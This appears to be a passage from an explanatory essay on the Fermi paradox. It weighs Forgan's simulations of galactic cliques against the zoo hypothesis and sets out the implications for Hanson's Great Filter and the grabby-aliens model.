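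Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, supposed that the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets and that each produces one technological civilization. If civilizations last about 5,000 years, only one exists at a time on average. They estimated that two civilizations would need to last about 100,000 years to find each other. With lifetimes between these two figures, civilizations could exist at the same time without ever knowing it, and so could not form a Club.

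Rahvar and Rouhani treated 5,000 years as an upper limit on the typical lifetime of a civilization because we have not detected any. That inference fails if the zoo hypothesis is true, because long-lived civilizations would then exist but be hiding. They acknowledged that civilizations might choose not to communicate.

### Messages that outlive their senders

A rule could outlast the civilization that made it if others passed it on. Forgan's grouping procedure doesn't include this, since it tests each civilization only against a leader. Tsumura (2026) modeled it in *Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks*. In his simulations, civilizations arise at a steady rate, all last equally long, and forward every message they receive. A civilization that arises while a message is reaching its planet can forward it for its whole lifetime, so a chain of relays can continue long after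 the original sender has died.

One of Tsumura's model galaxies has about 91 civilizations at a time. Each lasts about 6,100 years, and others can detect its signals up to 6,100 light-years away. Relayed messages still reached half the civilizations located 8.7 kpc from the galactic center, slightly farther out than the Sun, and a larger share of those closer in. Relaying required only about 10 percent more civilizations than a network in which each could hear some of the others.

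But relays can't carry a message across a long period when nobody is alive to receive it. In Forgan's runs with 500 civilizations and the narrowest spread, about 20 are alive at once at the peak, so relays could connect most of them. With the widest spread, usually none are alive, and relays would make almost no difference. Tsumura also assumed that every civilization cooperates. If only half forwarded messages, the network would need about twice as many civilizations.

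A durable object might cross the gaps that relays can't. *Dust to Dust* (2026) notes that civilizations are separated in time as well as in space, and suggests looking for relics that could bridge that separation. Balbi and Ćirković argued that a technosignature's lifetime is almost entirely independent of its makers' lifetime. A civilization that died out early could leave a beacon in a stable orbit that stayed detectable for a billion years.

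In Forgan's model, a beacon that broadcast for 6 million years could replace a first civilization that lived that long. This would violate his condition that both sides can communicate, but later civilizations would still hear the rule before they could develop their own. It is less clear whether they would follow the rule, since nobody would be left to enforce it if the beacon's makers were extinct.

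## What does the result mean for the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter?

Even if civilizations formed several cliques, we might still hear from none of them, because two groups that never influenced each other could both decide to leave Earth alone. The zoo hypothesis therefore depends on how many groups must separately make that decision.

Suppose each group has a 90 percent chance of choosing silence and can hold all its members to that choice. With three groups, the number Forgan reported for crowded galaxies with closely spaced arrivals, the chance that all of them keep quiet is about 73 percent. With 45 groups, which is closer to what his published grouping rule implies, it is under 1 percent. With 500 civilizations deciding separately, it is practically zero. Cliques are therefore worse for the zoo hypothesis than a Club, but much better than no groups.

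The zoo hypothesis also explains the absence of radio signals more easily than the absence of alien colonists on Earth. A group that died out a million years ago can't send us signals today, so only the few groups whose signals could be arriving now have to agree not to transmit. For there to be no colonists, every group that could have come here at any time in Earth's history must have stayed away.

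Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) describes an attempt by Amri Wandel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to shorten that period. If aliens care only about technological societies, they had no reason to visit Earth until recently and would have to hide for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred. But then no civilization could be interested in planets with simpler life. The astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch objected in Big Think that humans would be excited to visit any planet with life, advanced or not.

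### How a zoo could survive without a Club

Earth may lie in a region where the local clique favors silence. Forgan suggested this in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, where he described a "conservative clique bent on non-contact". But the groups in his model overlap in space, so a conservative clique would have neighbors with other views, and he pointed out that these neighbors could ignore its treaties. According to Centauri Dreams, David Brin also noted decades ago that new stars gradually move close to the Sun, because stars at different distances from the galactic center orbit at different rates. A quarantine lasting billions of years would therefore need the cooperation of much of the galaxy.

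A local zoo is more plausible if one civilization physically controls the space around Earth. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) considers civilizations that explore the galaxy with machines that copy themselves. In some of its scenarios, a single civilization controls the zone that includes Earth, which weakens the objection that many civilizations would have to agree. Forgan's groups don't hold territory in this way because their members share only a culture.

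Even an owner with complete control of nearby space would find it easier to turn back ships than messages. Economist Robin Hanson's *The Great Filter* (1998) points out that the energy of a single star might power an intermittent signal detectable across the universe. The owner would have to block such signals or persuade distant civilizations not to send them. Science fiction writer James Cambias, cited in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), adds that the zookeepers would have to tell other civilizations to keep out, and that such a large operation would give off heat and radiation that we could detect. His second point is weaker if a few small probes could guard the zoo.

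Cliques might also agree on a rule after they meet. Forgan suggested that they could negotiate a common policy, "agree to disagree", or submit to a dominant clique that imposed its culture on the rest. A clique could also abandon a treaty as new members joined or its circumstances changed. He thought if a single galactic culture does keep the zoo, some cliques have most likely imposed it on others by political or military means.

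A later agreement among the cliques could explain why we hear nothing now, if it took effect before humans built radio telescopes. It would not explain why nobody settled on Earth before the agreement. The cliques would also have to exist at the same time to reach one. In Forgan's runs with the most widely spread arrival times, most civilizations die before the next one appears, so they have nobody to negotiate with.

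Separate cultures could also reach the same rule without contact. In 2011, Forgan summarized Hair's argument as requiring all civilizations to evolve toward similar standards of conduct, which a dominant culture would make much easier. Without a dominant culture, the similarity would need another cause, such as every civilization learning from its own history that contact tends to harm the weaker side. The number of cliques would then hardly matter, because they would all adopt the same policy.

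Critics call this kind of reasoning the "monocultural fallacy". Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) coined the term in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* for explanations that might fit one culture of one species but that people extend to every culture of every species throughout the galaxy's history. They built on Hart's argument about the inhabitants of Vega, and their examples include aliens who all dislike travel, destroy themselves or refuse to admit "immature" species to an interstellar club. They also argued that saying only a few spacefaring species have ever existed, so that only a few need to agree, amounts to conceding that intelligent life is rare.

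The objection leaves open the possibility that a common cause could produce a common rule, but supporters of the zoo hypothesis have to say what the cause is and why it never fails. Hanson expected civilizations to differ in language, culture and bodily form, but much less in choices that would put them at a serious disadvantage in reproducing. Groups that use available resources tend to outgrow groups that leave them alone, so if selection makes civilizations alike, it is more likely to make them expand than to make them all keep a nature reserve.

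### Does the anthropic principle help?

In his 2011 paper, Forgan concluded that the zoo hypothesis was defensible only on weak anthropic grounds. The weak anthropic principle is the observation that we can only find ourselves in conditions that allow us to exist. Forgan thought that an early civilization was unlikely to last long enough to bring all later ones under its rule, but the universe contains so many galaxies that it might happen in some, and we could be living in one of them.

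This shows that a zoo is possible, but we also need to know how many observers live in zoos compared with other silent places. Wright and colleagues described the main alternative, in which advanced life may be common in the universe, but perhaps a species like ours can only arise in an "empty" galaxy, where nobody colonized its planet first. Such a galaxy would look just as silent to us as a zoo.

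Suppose, with invented numbers, that among a million galaxies 10 are zoos and 1,000 have produced only one civilization each. If each zoo shelters one young civilization, only 10 of the 1,010 civilizations that hear silence live in zoos, or about 1 percent. If each zoo shelters 100, half of the civilizations that hear silence live in zoos. The anthropic defense therefore works only if zoos are common enough, or each shelters enough young civilizations, that a large share of the civilizations that hear silence live in zoos.

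The anthropic principle may help to explain why nobody settled Earth, but it does not explain why we hear no signals. Colonists who took over Earth long ago would have prevented our existence, but radio messages would not have. We could exist in a galaxy with three cliques that send signals, so our existence gives us no reason to expect a quiet one.

### The zoo hypothesis or nothing

Doubts about the zoo hypothesis matter more if the other explanations are even worse. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) reviewed the proposed answers to the Fermi paradox and concluded that either technological civilizations are extremely rare or absent in the galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding.

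They reached this conclusion by elimination. Interstellar travel seems possible, since even spacecraft as slow as Voyager could reach other stars given enough time. Self-destruction or a preference for staying home would explain why we see no other civilizations only if it applied to every one. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, they argue that tendencies toward self-destruction or colonization presumably vary among civilizations, so the more civilizations there have been, the more should have survived and expanded. We don't see any that did. If there have only ever been a few civilizations, it is not surprising that none expanded.

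The zoo hypothesis faces the same difficulty. Crawford tends to favor the view that advanced civilizations are rare, while Schulze-Makuch leaned toward the zoo in his Big Think article. This was partly because he found it hard to reconcile the idea that humanity is the only advanced civilization with the Copernican principle, the idea that humans have no privileged place in the cosmos. He suggested that early civilizations might have set rules for later visitors, though he admitted such rules could be hard to enforce.

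They bet a bottle of whiskey on whether convincing evidence of technological life elsewhere will turn up within 15 years. Schulze-Makuch bet that it will. The bet is an imperfect test of their disagreement. He will lose if he is right about the zoo but the aliens hide perfectly. Detecting a civilization that isn't hiding would win him the bet, but it would count against both of their preferred explanations.

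Forgan's result favors Crawford's side, but only for a zoo run by many civilizations. In a crowded galaxy, some process has to get separate cliques to agree. If only one alien civilization is within contact range, no agreement is necessary, as Forgan noted in 2011. His simulations therefore count least against a zoo run by a single civilization. But that version requires civilizations to be rare, at least nearby, and the zoo hypothesis was supposed to explain the lack of contact in a crowded galaxy.

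### Dust that no quarantine could stop

Crawford returned to the problem in his June 2026 paper, where he looked for traces that even hidden civilizations would leave. He began by assuming, optimistically, that one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist now, and the nearest is probably several thousand light-years away. But about 10 billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, or roughly one for every ten stars.

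Those civilizations would have left a lot of debris. Building on a proposal Alexey Arkhipov made in the 1990s, Crawford argued that any civilization active in space produces some, especially if it mines asteroids or abandons large structures that later grind themselves to pieces. Light from the parent star would push the smallest fragments, such as micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, into interstellar space. Some would drift into the Solar System, and aliens guarding Earth might have no way to stop them. Crawford proposed looking for these "Arkhipov particles" in the soil of the Moon and planets.

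The search covers billions of years, and it can work even if the makers no longer exist or never came here. This would allow a test of a part of the zoo hypothesis that other researchers have set aside. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011), for example, classes any deliberate concealment by an advanced civilization as an "untestable zoo hypothesis".

A particle of alien alloy would show that another civilization had once worked in space, but not that it still existed or was hiding from us. A thorough search that found no such particles would count against a zoo maintained by many civilizations, since a galaxy with many spacefaring civilizations should contain a lot of them. It would be much weaker evidence against a zoo maintained by only one or two.

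Planets with rich biospheres would also be hard to hide. Crawford suggested that if astronomers find many of them but no signs of technology, we might suspect that civilizations are concealing themselves. The same observation would fit a Great Filter that almost always stops complex life from developing technology.

### Hanson's Great Filter

The idea that something stops it is the Great Filter, the name Hanson gave in 1998 to whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter leads to a civilization visible across space. He listed nine steps on the way:

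1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single-celled life
4. Complex single-celled life
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Multicellular life
7. Animals with big brains that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. Colonization on a large scale

Hanson argued that life expands into whatever space and resources it can reach, and that a few colonists are enough to start, even if everyone else stays home. Advanced colonists would change the places they settled, for instance by surrounding stars with solar collectors. Yet the stars and galaxies we see look natural. Out of roughly a billion trillion stars, none seems to have produced an expanding civilization that has reached us, so at least one of the steps to such a civilization must be much harder than it looks.

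If the hard steps are behind us, the filter is early, and humanity may have a long future. A late filter would mean that something ahead of us usually destroys civilizations like ours or permanently stops them from expanding. This is why Hanson thought finding extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. If life arose independently on Mars, for example, the steps up to single-celled life would be easy, and more of the filter would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in our future.

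How quickly life reached each stage on Earth is a poor guide to how hard the steps were. Hanson compared evolution to trying to pick five locks in one hour by trial and error, when the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost every attempt fails, but in the rare successes, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 14 minutes on average, because the hour would have run out if they had taken much longer. Life on Earth is a similar success, since otherwise nobody would be here to study it. A step that took a few hundred million years here might therefore take trillions of years on a typical planet.

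Hanson estimated that there might be eleven difficult steps, including finding a suitable planet and surviving our present stage. If the chance of passing each averaged 1 in 100, the chance of passing all eleven would be 1 in 10²², which is small enough to explain why 10²¹ stars have produced nothing visible. He thought most of the filter lay in biological evolution.

### How a zoo would block the argument

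Hanson's argument treats the silence as evidence that hardly anyone completes all nine steps. If the zoo hypothesis is true, many civilizations may have survived and spread, and we don't see them because they are hiding. The silence would then give us no reason to think that life is rare or that civilizations die young. (Hanson discussed the zoo as one possible explanation of the filter, since universal restraint would also prevent visible expansion. But a filter of that kind would be no threat to our survival.)

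Hanson found it easy to believe that aliens might leave a few places as nature reserves, but nearly everything we can see looks untouched. Unless colonized stars happen to look natural, the aliens would need to maintain what he called a "common zoo", setting aside most visible matter and punishing anyone who signals to the inhabitants. A Galactic Club could do this only within the Milky Way, so even a successful Club would leave other galaxies unexplained and would not remove the whole filter.

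Hanson also anticipated the problem that Forgan later simulated. With faster-than-light travel, the first civilization could spread quickly and impose conservation on all latecomers. Without it, he wrote, a large majority of civilizations would somehow have to acquire the same preference on their own.

*The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* does not discuss the Great Filter, but if cliques make the zoo hypothesis less likely, some kind of filter becomes more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone who has taken the silence into account gives an early filter a probability of 45 percent, a late filter 15 percent and a zoo 40 percent. If Forgan's result leads them to cut the zoo's weight to a quarter of its former value, the weights become 45, 15 and 10. Dividing each by their total of 70 gives new probabilities of about 64 percent for an early filter, 21 percent for a late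 filter and 14 percent for a zoo.

| Explanation | Before | Weight after | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 45% | 45 | about 64% |
| Late filter | 15% | 15 | about 21% |
| Zoo | 40% | 10 | about 14% |

The probability of a late filter has risen from 15 to 21 percent, which is mildly bad news for humanity, but an early filter is still three times as likely. Doubting the zoo hypothesis raises both probabilities in proportion, so it doesn't help us decide between them. *The Great Filter isn’t magic either* makes the same point about the silence itself, which rules out the absence of any filter but doesn't change the odds between early and late. Changing those odds takes evidence about particular steps. For instance, nuclear war could explain the silence by itself only if it ended something like 99.999 percent of civilizations.

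The factor of a quarter is also invented, and Forgan's simulation can't supply the real one. The reduction should be large for someone who believed in a crowded zoo run by a Club, but small for someone who believed in a zoo with a single keeper.

### Lifetimes and the late filter

Evidence about how long civilizations last would bear on whether a Galactic Club could exist. A Club needs long-lived members, or at least a first civilization that keeps transmitting until the last one arrives. A late filter that killed every civilization within a few thousand years would therefore rule it out. Someone who thinks technological societies nearly always destroy themselves early can't also use a Club to explain the silence.

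The conflict is less severe if a few civilizations survive the late filter. One survivor among thousands could maintain the zoo alone, with no other civilizations to persuade. But that survivor would also weaken the late filter as an explanation of the silence, because it would have had time to colonize the galaxy. The zoo hypothesis would then have to explain why the survivor stayed hidden.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) took the filter argument further, but it assumed that the zoo hypothesis is false. Its model contains "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and die only if others displace them. The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. In it, grabby civilizations eventually fill most of space, so a species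 like ours has to arise before they take over its region.

Hanson and colleagues estimated that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. They also considered quiet civilizations, which are harder to see, and supposed that some of them become grabby. We can expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of that change is below about 1 in 10,000. If the chance were higher, quiet civilizations that common would produce more grabby ones than the model allows.

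The estimates by Hanson and colleagues leave few quiet aliens to run a zoo, but they aren't independent evidence against the zoo hypothesis. They rely on our being outside any grabby civilization's territory, which Hanson and colleagues inferred from the natural appearance of our surroundings. If we live in a zoo, that appearance is deceptive and the inference fails.
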